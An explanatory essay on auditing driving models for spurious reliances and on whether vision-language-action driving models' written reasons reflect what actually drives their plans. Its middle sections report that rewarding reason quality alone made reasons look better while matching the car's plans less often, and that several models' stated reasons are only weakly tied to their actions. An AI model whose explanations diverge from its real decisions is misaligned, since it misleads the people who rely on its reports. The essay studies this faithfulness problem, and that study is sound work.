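Heatmaps, scenario tests, edited photographs and internal features have all suggested candidates, such as PilotNet's bushes, Pylot's two-wheelers and the colour of the car ahead in GTRS. For most of these, nobody has yet run the tests that would confirm or reject them. A tester who wanted to do so would work through five checks:

1. Make sure that the edit changed the feature and as little else as possible.
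2. Compare the change in the plan with the change caused by a negative control.
3. Repeat the comparison on fresh scenes.
4. Let the model drive with and without the feature, to see whether the effect survives in closed loop.
5. Decide whether the reliance is spurious or legitimate.

This order puts the quick checks first, since a program can compare two images in a fraction of a second, while a simulated drive can take several minutes. The order also matters because later checks may not reveal an earlier mistake. For example, if erasing a van always leaves a smear on the road and the model reacts to the smear, the effect will recur in new scenes even though the missing van doesn't cause it.

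### Checking the edit and choosing the control

The tester can use a separate object detector to confirm that an object is gone from the edited image, as Yang and colleagues did with pedestrians. The detector can't confirm that the rest of the scene stayed the same, so the tester can also subtract the edited image from the original. Any difference outside the intended area means that the edit changed too much.

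Retouching 19 other patches of the scene, similar to the van in size and distance, turns the negative control into a simple statistical test. If the van mattered no more than these patches, retouching it would have a 1 in 20 chance of changing the plan the most.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the analysis on a network with random weights as a further control, as in the sanity checks for heatmaps. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, the paper finds that some activations in a language model with random weights correlate with whether a film review is positive.

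Removing a van changes thousands of pixels, so even a randomised driving model would shift its output. If the van's effect stands out from those of the control patches as clearly in the randomised model as in the trained one, it is weak evidence of anything the trained model learned.

### Why most first findings are false

Suppose a search yields 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are critical. The tester works at the 5% significance level, so a feature that doesn't matter still passes the test 5% of the time. The tester also uses enough scenes for 80% power, so a critical feature passes 80% of the time. On average, 8 of the 10 critical features pass, but so do about 50 of the other 990. Only one finding in seven is real. In general,

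$$\text{share of findings that are real} = \frac{\text{power} \times R}{\text{power} \times R + \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the significance level and $R$ the ratio of real to unreal candidates before testing, here 10 to 990.

John Ioannidis made this argument famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. The share of positive results that are correct depends heavily on how many candidates were true to begin with. In an example from *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and 64% of positive results are correct with 80% power but only 40% with 30% power. Driving tests can need a lot of data to reach high power. Yang and colleagues estimate that showing that a model responds to danger at all would take between 57 and 1,326 frames for five of their six models.

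A confirmation round retests the surviving candidates on scenes that were not used to select them. The table assumes the same power and significance level each time.

| Stage | Critical features | False candidates | Share that are critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After the first round | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| After one confirmation round | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| After two confirmation rounds | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

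Each round also misses a fifth of the critical features, so failing one test doesn't prove that a feature is unimportant. Only about 57 candidates remain after the first round, so the tester can reduce this loss by testing each one on 17 times as many scenes, with the same total number of scenes as in the first round. If this raises the power to 95% and allows a significance level of 1%, the confirmation round leaves 7.6 critical features and 0.5 false ones.

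Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, show that replication generally raises the share of findings that are true. They cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

The calculation assumes that a false candidate has an independent 5% chance of passing each round. Neighbouring frames from one drive are not independent, so the fresh scenes should come from other drives. A faulty edit also violates the assumption, because the same fault recurs in each round. The tester should also settle the edit, the measurement and the threshold before looking at the new scenes, as Yang and colleagues did for Singapore.

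Another simplification is the assumption that a feature either matters or doesn't. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* redoes the calculation with effects of all sizes and counts an effect as true only if it exceeds a minimum size of interest. Driving tests also need a minimum, such as a shift of half a metre. With enough scenes, even a one-centimetre shift becomes statistically significant, but it doesn't make a feature critical.

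### From a changed plan to a changed drive

A change to a single plan may not change how the car drives. A driving model makes a new plan several times a second, so the car carries out only the beginning of each one. If removing a van changes only the last half-second of a 2.5-second plan, the car may drive exactly as before.

Small effects can also build up. Suppose a feature makes each plan 1% slower than the car's current speed, and the model plans twice a second. After ten seconds, the car is driving 18% slower if nothing corrects the slowdown. A tester who ran an open-loop test of one plan would probably dismiss the 1% as noise.

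To check whether the van slows the car, the tester can simulate the same street several times with the van and several times without it, and compare the car's speed as it passes that spot. The comparison is most reliable near the van. Further on, the slower car reaches the next junction later and meets different traffic, so the van is no longer the only difference between the runs.

Closed-loop evidence of this kind is scarce, and Guo and colleagues leave closed-loop tests of CADET to future work.

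### How CADET scores a reliance

CADET automates a first judgement of whether a trained model's reliance on an object is spurious. It looks for objects that strongly affect the plan but are unlikely to get in the car's way.

The program first deletes each detected object in turn and measures its reliance. Dividing by the largest reliance in the scene gives the object's influence $\tilde{I}_i$, which is 1 for the most influential object. The program then estimates how plausible it is that the object could matter:

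$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence that the object exists, and $\pi_i$ is the overlap between the car's corridor and the object's current or expected position. The urgency $\tau_i$ rises towards 1 as a collision gets closer, and is 0 for an object that is moving away or standing clear of the path. The weight $\omega_i$ depends on the type of object and is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The final score is

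$$\text{PCR}_i = \tilde{I}_i\,(1-\rho_i)\,(1+\lambda\sigma_i)$$

where $\sigma_i$ measures how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as sun, rain and night, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this variation. CADET flags an object as spurious if its score exceeds 0.5. If $\rho_i$ is at least 0.6, the score is set to zero, so that the program never flags an object that could plausibly matter.

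For example, without the variation term, a mailbox with an influence of 0.8 and a plausibility of 0.05 scores 0.76 and is flagged. A car ahead with an influence of 1 and a plausibility of 0.8 scores zero. A tree with an influence of 0.01 scores close to zero because the model hardly uses it.

### Benchmarks with planted answers

Real recordings don't show when a planner relies on something it shouldn't, so Guo and colleagues built SpurGen, a benchmark in which they knew the answers. Its toy planner brakes for real hazards, but also for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards only in sunshine. The 400 scenes contain 1,781 objects, and in 255 cases the planner relies on an object that should not matter.

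The table compares CADET with three simpler rules. The last column shows the F1 score with strong noise added to the detected positions, speeds and confidence values.

| Objects that the rule flags | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Low plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Influence that varies with conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
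| High influence and low plausibility (CADET) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

A rule that flags features by influence alone catches the mailboxes but also the real hazards, and one that uses only plausibility flags every distant tree, including those that don't affect the planner. The rule based on varying influence finds the billboards but misses the mailboxes, because the planner brakes for them in every condition. It also flags pedestrians, because the planner drives more cautiously around them at night.

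CADET's advantage is large, but the benchmark suits it. The planner's legitimate reasons to brake are closing distances and vehicles entering its corridor, and CADET's plausibility formula measures much the same things. The F1 of 0.92 therefore shows that the method works when every legitimate reason to brake is geometric. Even then, it missed some mailboxes near the edge of the lane and sometimes flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in. The variation term had no effect in SpurGen, so the benchmark doesn't test it.

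Planted answers can also test whether people can find a feature that nobody has described to them, as in the OCTET study with its flawed right-turn classifier. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on artefacts they had added to the data. They tested three types of explanation, including attribution methods such as heatmaps. None worked well when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model did not use.

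*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a milder conclusion by comparing explanations of models that have a planted shortcut with explanations of models that don't. If the explanations differ, they contain some trace of the shortcut. But an engineer with one finished driving model has no copy without the shortcut to compare it with, and may not notice that trace. A realistic trial would have one team plant a shortcut in a driving model and another team search for it without any hints.

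### A test that the repair passes automatically

CADET can also repair a plan by deleting the flagged objects and planning again. One way to test a repair is to delete every implausible object and check that the repaired plan stays the same. If the repair has already deleted all of them, the test can't change the plan, so the repair gets a perfect score even if the plausibility formula is wrong. Guo and colleagues found this perfect score of 1.00 on all four versions of their toy planner.

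Two other tests replaced this one. The first deletes objects that are stationary and well clear of the lane, identifying them from the program that generated the scene rather than from the plausibility score. The second inserts a new irrelevant object and compares the repaired plans with and without it. A score of 1 means the plan did not change.

| Repair | Objects deleted by the repair | Original test | Test with known positions | Test with an inserted object |
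|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 |
| Delete all implausible objects | 67% | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Delete what CADET flags | 13% | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 |

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a repair can pass the insertion test merely by deleting objects, although they claim that none can. The repair that deletes all implausible objects scores 0.993, because an object inserted clear of the lane is implausible and is deleted too. The test shows that the repair handles new objects, but not that it identified what the planner had been relying on.

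Deleting all implausible objects removes two thirds of the objects in the scene, and the planner had never relied on 72% of those. A tester should also check that the planner still reacts to real hazards after a repair. When a hazard changed, the plan moved in the right direction 69% of the time, both without a repair and with CADET's repair. When the repair deleted objects based only on their influence, this fell to 17%, because that repair had deleted many of the hazards.

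### The SparseDrive audit

Guo and colleagues also applied CADET to SparseDrive, a published end-to-end planner that uses six cameras. They deleted 4,016 detected objects, one at a time, from 81 nuScenes frames. Deleting an object changed the plan by an average of 4.6% when the object's plausibility was at least 0.6, and by 0.5% when it was below 0.2. Before rounding, the first average is 9.5 times the second, so SparseDrive responds mainly to objects that could matter.

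The results for single frames are less reassuring, because the most influential implausible object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, slightly more than an average plausible object did. If the whole plan stretches or shrinks evenly, this change moves the far end of a 20 m plan by about a metre. Guo and colleagues conclude that the planner does rely on implausible objects, but only in particular frames.

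This comparison is weaker than it looks because it compares a maximum with an average. Each frame contains about 50 objects, most of them implausible, and the largest of 40 or so random effects can be quite large even when most are small. The audit has no negative control on the real frames to measure how far a plan moves when a tester makes a harmless change to an object's entry.

The influence score adds to the problem, because the most influential object in a frame always scores 1. If a frame contains only implausible objects, CADET will flag at least one of them, however little it affects the plan. This may happen often, because one part of the analysis includes only 64 plausible objects, so at least 17 of the 81 frames had no plausible objects.

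Deleting the flagged objects increased the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.89 to 0.96 m. Guo and colleagues take this small change as evidence that the distance measure can't detect spurious reliance. But some of the flagged objects may have been useful. A row of parked cars shows where the road runs, and Roelofs and colleagues suspected that their forecasting models used parked cars this way. Replacing the cars with a hedge along the same line would show whether SparseDrive needs the cars or only the line.

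### Objects that matter without getting in the way

Suppose a ball rolls out from between two parked cars. While it is heading into the lane, its expected path overlaps the autonomous vehicle's corridor, so CADET treats it as plausible. Once it has crossed the lane and is rolling away, the overlap and urgency fall to zero. A careful driver still brakes because a child may run after the ball, but CADET would flag a model that braked for the same reason. If the detector has no class for balls, the ball may have no entry, and then CADET can't test it.

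Brake lights two vehicles ahead cause a different problem. The braking car is in the corridor, but the nearer car half hides it, so the detector's confidence may be only 0.3. With a class weight of 1, the braking car's plausibility can't exceed 0.3. If it has the greatest influence in the scene, it scores at least 0.7 and CADET flags it, although braking early for those lights is good driving. When the detector is confident, CADET doesn't flag the car, whether the model is responding to its brake lights or to the colour of its paint.

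The ball and the brake lights matter because they indicate that something else may happen, but CADET's formula measures only whether the object itself could get in the way. The same problem arises with locations. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to slow at every intersection because other vehicles often brake there, which they call a spurious shortcut. But a driver who can't see into the side road has a good reason to slow down.

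The best reply is that a person can review each flag before accepting it. CADET flagged an average of 1.63 objects per SparseDrive frame, which are far easier to review than all 50. This is a good defence of CADET as an audit, but it doesn't justify the automatic repair, which would delete the ball from the model's input before anyone had reviewed the flag.

A tester can also settle some hard cases by changing what an object indicates without changing the object itself. For example, the tester could put a high wall directly behind the parked van so that nobody could step out. A model that slows because pedestrians might be hidden should then drive faster, while one that responds to the van's appearance should slow as before. The result won't always be clear, since a model may have learned to slow for every van because some of them hide people. That habit has a sensible origin, but slowing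 is unnecessary when a wall stands behind the van.

### Retraining without the features that seem weak

A tester may also want to confirm that a feature does not matter. In *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*, Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this by training a second model without the features that seemed weak in the first. Their model predicts whether a vehicle on a German motorway will stay in its lane or move left or right from 47 descriptions of the vehicle and its surroundings, such as "close" for the gap ahead or "critical" for the time to collision.

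The model learned a graph of causes from 450,000 samples of drone recordings. Experts had ruled out impossible arrows, such as one from a future lane change to the present traffic. The researchers then used the graph to estimate how much a feature $X$ affects the probability of a manoeuvre $y$:

$$P(Y=y \mid \mathrm{do}(X=x')) - P(Y=y \mid \mathrm{do}(X=x))$$

Changing the vehicle's sideways motion from "centred" to "moving right" raised the probability of a lane change by 0.498. When the researchers replaced this feature with random values, the effect fell to −0.001, as it should. It stayed close to 0.5 when they added a random common cause or used only 80% of the data. These checks can reveal coding errors and chance findings, but adding a random common cause does not show how a real, unrecorded confounder would change the result.

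A vehicle already moving sideways is likely to change lanes, so the researchers retrained the model on the five seconds before any sideways motion began. The effects of sideways speed and acceleration fell to between 0.07 and 0.09. They then trained another model without these two features. In the last second before the motion began, its F1 score was 78.1%, compared with 78.5% for the model that had them. Removing the features lowered the F1 score by an average of 0.4 points over eight one-second intervals.

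Manzour and colleagues take this as support for their estimates. But retraining tests the data more than the original model, as with the driving models retrained without a camera. Before a vehicle starts to move sideways, its sideways speed contains little information about what it will do next, so a new model performs nearly as well without it. The original model could still have relied on small, meaningless variations in that speed.

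A model retrained without a feature can also use other features in its place. For example, time to collision with the vehicle ahead had an effect of 0.451 in the model trained on the whole manoeuvre, but it is calculated from the gap and the relative speed, which the model also receives. A model trained without time to collision might therefore predict almost as well, even though the original relied on it heavily. Retraining without two strong features, or two chosen at random, would show whether the small loss is meaningful. Altering the sideways speed in the original model's input would test that model directly.

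The model in the study predicts what other drivers will do and does not itself drive. Sideways speed is a good clue for predicting a lane change, whether or not it causes the change. But a driving model that moved left because it was already drifting left would be showing causal confusion.

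## Driving models that state their reasons

Some driving models write a reason alongside each plan, such as "slow down for the pedestrian at the crosswalk". These are vision-language-action models, which are built on a language model that can produce sentences as well as a path. The reason is another output of the network, so it can describe the street correctly but misidentify what changed the plan. The reasons would have to be accurate for a tester to identify the model's critical features from them without editing any images.

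### How Alpamayo-R1 writes a reason and a plan

NVIDIA describes one such model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It receives two seconds of camera images and the car's recent motion, and works in three steps:

1. A language model with an image encoder turns the images and motion into internal activations.
2. The language model writes a reason of about 40 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the stored activations for the images, the motion and the reason. It starts from random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them into a path for the next six seconds.

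The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, 70 of them for writing the reason.

The action expert reads the reason before producing the path, so the reason can affect the path. But the action expert also has the images and the motion, and could produce the same path without using the reason. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some other models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, and that the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text. The two can still agree, because both depend on the same scene.

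### Where the reasons come from

Alpamayo-R1 learned to write reasons from NVIDIA's Chain of Causation dataset of 700,000 labelled video segments. A human annotator first watches only the two seconds before a chosen moment, which is typically half a second before the driver reacted, and lists what might have influenced the driver. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from a fixed list, and writes a sentence linking the decision to its causes. This order keeps annotators from citing something the driver couldn't yet have seen. Models such as GPT-5 produce most of the labels in a similar way, and humans verify about a tenth.

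The annotators and GPT-5 infer a plausible cause for the driver's braking without knowing the actual one. The training therefore teaches Alpamayo-R1 to say what a person would probably say about such a scene, rather than to report what its own action expert used.

This is a particular problem when searching for unlisted features. NVIDIA counts remarks such as "sunny weather" as superficial, and its labels include only factors that directly influenced the driver's decision. Such labels are sensible explanations of human driving, but a model whose plans depend on the lighting will have seen few examples that give lighting as a reason. This may matter in practice, because Yang and colleagues found that darkening the image moved the plans of the related Alpamayo-1.5 about four times as far as erasing a pedestrian did.

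### Better reasons that match the plan less often

After this training, NVIDIA improved a small version of Alpamayo-R1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. One reward came from a separate reasoning model, which graded each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. Another came from a rule-based program, which converted the planned path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and checked whether they matched the behaviour described in the reason. A third reward penalised unsafe paths.

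| Training | Grade of the reason | Share of reasons that match the plan | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reward for reasons and matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for its stated reasons, the grade for those reasons rose by almost half, but they matched the car's planned driving less often. Someone who read only the reasons would have thought the model had improved, even though the reasons had become a worse guide to what the car was about to do.

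Adding the matching reward raised the share to 0.85, so training can make a model's words match its actions more often. But the program compares only the manoeuvre, not its cause. "Slow down for the pedestrian" matches any plan that slows down, including one that slows because of a parked van.

### Masking the cause of an accident

In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) tested whether models that write about causes also respond to them. They trained two versions of each of five vision-language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Both versions take a video as input, report whether there is an accident and what caused it, and then choose to stop, slow down or keep the same speed. One version also writes and answers a what-if question before choosing, for example answering that there would have been no collision if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal.

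The researchers combined three existing collections of driving videos, using 6,661 videos for training and 1,344 for testing. A larger model wrote the descriptions, what-ifs and decisions used as labels. People checked 100 of these and found major errors or invented objects in 14.

Writing what-ifs made most of the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for instance, chose correctly in 45.7% of the scenes that required a stop, up from 21.7%. But its accuracy in scenes where it should have kept its speed fell from 59.3% to 45.1%. In normal driving videos without accidents, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% for the version without what-ifs.

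Oh and Lee then took frames from before the collision and masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or part of the background. The table shows how often each mask changed the model's decision.

| Model | Cause, no what-ifs | Irrelevant object, no what-ifs | Background, no what-ifs | Cause, with what-ifs | Irrelevant object, with what-ifs | Background, with what-ifs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
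| InternVL2-1B | 45.5% | 46.3% | 47.5% | 49.4% | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| InternVL2-2B | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.2% | 38.2% | 37.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.4% | 39.6% | 41.4% | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% |

The researchers also trained two of the models further with reinforcement learning, which gave six more versions with similar results. On average across all 16 versions, the models changed their decisions in 43.8% of cases when the cause was hidden, 43.5% when an irrelevant object was hidden and 43.8% when background was hidden. People changed their decisions much more often when the cause was hidden than in the other two conditions, so hiding it removed something that matters to human drivers.

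The what-ifs didn't make the models more selective. In the versions that generated them, masking the cause changed the decision slightly less often, on average, than masking an irrelevant object did.

A change rate of 44% for a patch of background is very high, and some of it may be chance. Oh and Lee don't report how often a model changes its decision when it is given the same unmasked video twice, but other results suggest that this could happen often. Without what-ifs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right in 21.7% of the stop scenes when it answered once, and right at least once in 16 attempts in 76.7% of them. If the masking test also drew its answers at random, this noise could hide a modest response to the real cause.

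The models also missed many hazards. A model that keeps its speed because it failed to detect a pedestrian would not be expected to change its decision when the pedestrian is masked. A better test would use only scenes in which the model stopped and named the object that the researchers then masked. The models were fairly small and chose between three actions instead of planning a path. Oh and Lee caution that the result may not extend to specialised driving models such as Alpamayo-R1.

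### Correct answers and human labels

A tester can also check whether the model's words depend on the image. DriveBench, a 2025 collection of driving questions, tests whether answers stay plausible when the image is degraded or removed. A language model can answer "crossing pedestrians" when asked what to watch for at a junction, even if it hasn't detected any, because that is usually a sensible answer. If it gives the same answer for a black image, its original answer isn't evidence that it detected a pedestrian. It may still have used the original image, so the tester should also remove the pedestrian from an otherwise clear picture.

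Most tests of stated reasons compare them with labels. The labels in Xiaomi EV's *DriveFoundry* (2026) link factors in a scene to possible decisions and their likely outcomes. Annotators produce the labels with help from a vision-language model, and experts correct them. A tester can use such labels to score whether a driving model's output contains the right key factors and the right decision.

High scores for both factors and decisions would not show that the named factors influenced the decisions. Suppose 100 street scenes each contain a pedestrian about to cross and a parked van, and the labels give the pedestrian as the reason to slow. A model that names the pedestrian and slows in 95 of the scenes scores 95% on each. Its scores would be the same even if the van caused it to slow every time. If it correctly named the van instead, its factor score would fall to zero. Scoring against these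 labels rewards the model for naming what should matter, which is useful for teaching it about traffic but can penalise an accurate report of an unlisted feature.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared answers with plans more directly. They wrote 7,285 questions about causes in nuScenes scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. They also prepared reference paths for 1,000 altered situations. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Across models, accuracy on the questions was unrelated to accuracy on the paths. When the researchers described a change in words, most models either overreacted or planned as if nothing had changed.

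A model that ignores a described red light may be relying on its camera, which still shows a green one. This is reasonable, so the path test doesn't show how the model would respond to a real red light. But the results do show that how well a model answers causal questions is a poor guide to how well it plans.

### What better driving can show

There is good evidence that training on reasons can improve driving. On difficult scenes, NVIDIA compared a version of Alpamayo-R1 trained on reasons with one trained on the same recordings without the reasons. Training on reasons reduced the average error of the best of six proposed paths from 0.99 to 0.87 m. In 75 simulated closed-loop scenarios, it reduced the share of drives that left the road from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two to three percentage points, so this difference may be due to chance.

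These gains could come from the training rather than from the reasons the model writes while driving. To explain a scene, a model has to represent its traffic lights, pedestrians and junctions, and the planner can then use those representations regardless of the explanation the model writes. Xiaomi's results show that this is possible. Training its smallest model on perception, causes, planning, prediction and evaluation together reduced its path error by about 54% without adding any steps when the model plans. Learning about causes was only one of the five tasks, so it is unclear how much it contributed.

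A model can also reduce its average error on nuScenes by turning less often, because the dataset consists mostly of straight driving. When Oh and Lee added what-ifs to the training of path-planning models, the share of planned paths that moved at least half a metre sideways fell from 6.6% to 1.9%. Even in scenes where the recorded car did move sideways, the share fell from 18.9% to 5.6%.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. When people evaluated the reasons given by a leading driving model, better reasons didn't consistently go with better paths. The researchers also developed a training method that improved faithfulness by 4% and 18% over two other methods, while keeping driving performance competitive.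 This suggests that developers can train for faithfulness, although the smaller gain is modest.

### Changing the words while the image stays the same

A tester can check whether a model's stated reason affects its plan by editing only the reason. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted the text, replaced it with dots, reversed the stated decision or inserted a decision from another scene. In one reversal, they changed a sentence about moving left around a truck into one about moving right.

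Their negative control was a paraphrase of the original reason. The effect of an edit is

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edit}}, a) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a)$$

where $a$ is the path planned with the original reason, $a_{\text{edit}}$ the path with the edited reason, $a_{\text{para}}$ the path with the paraphrase, and $D$ the distance between two paths. If reversing the decision moves the path by 0.8 m and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the change in meaning accounts for 0.5 m.

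Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras. They also erased objects that the models had named in their reasons and let the models write new reasons and plans. They conclude that the reasons are only weakly connected to the driving.

An effect can be small compared with that of blanking the cameras and still change how the car drives, because a blank image removes the whole scene. This may help explain why *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports a more favourable result from VLADriveBench, a set of tests in the CARLA simulator. Edits to Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning affected its actions, while ORION's reasoning had no causal role. ORION's result fits its design, since its planner takes an internal summary as input instead of the written text.

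Words that affect a decision may not do so through their meaning. Oh and Lee added text to videos of normal driving and counted how often Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained with what-if scenarios, chose to stop or slow down. The share rose from 69% without added text to 72% with text about a hazard and to 79% with harmless text.

A fuller test would change the image and the words separately and together. In the invented example below, the tester, not the model, writes the reason.

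| Image | Supplied reason | Planned distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | Slow down for the pedestrian | 10 m |
| Pedestrian present | Keep speed, the road is clear | 11 m |
| Pedestrian removed | Slow down for the pedestrian | 15 m |
| Pedestrian removed | Keep speed, the road is clear | 16 m |

Changing the words adds 1 m and removing the pedestrian adds 5 m. The pedestrian is critical and the reason names the right object, but most of the pedestrian's effect on the plan does not pass through the text. If the second row were 16 m and the third 10 m, the plan would depend entirely on the words. The explanation would then be a step in the decision, but one false sentence could make the car drive on towards a visible pedestrian. Weak dependence on the text can therefore make the car safer, even though it makes the explanation worse.

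### Using stated reasons to find candidates

Stated reasons are easy to collect, and unlike a heatmap they can describe a property or a relationship, such as a cyclist who is about to merge. A tester can search months of drives for the objects that a model names and check each one in the same way as any other candidate. If erasing a named object hardly changes the plan, that object probably didn't drive the decision, unless another object masked its effect.

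This search will miss features that the model has never learned to name, but some of them may show up where the model's stated reason doesn't match its plan. Suppose a car slows down in 40 places while stating that it is keeping its speed on a clear road. If the sun is low and directly ahead in 30 of those places, but rarely in the rest of the recordings, glare becomes a candidate cause even though no stated reason mentions it.
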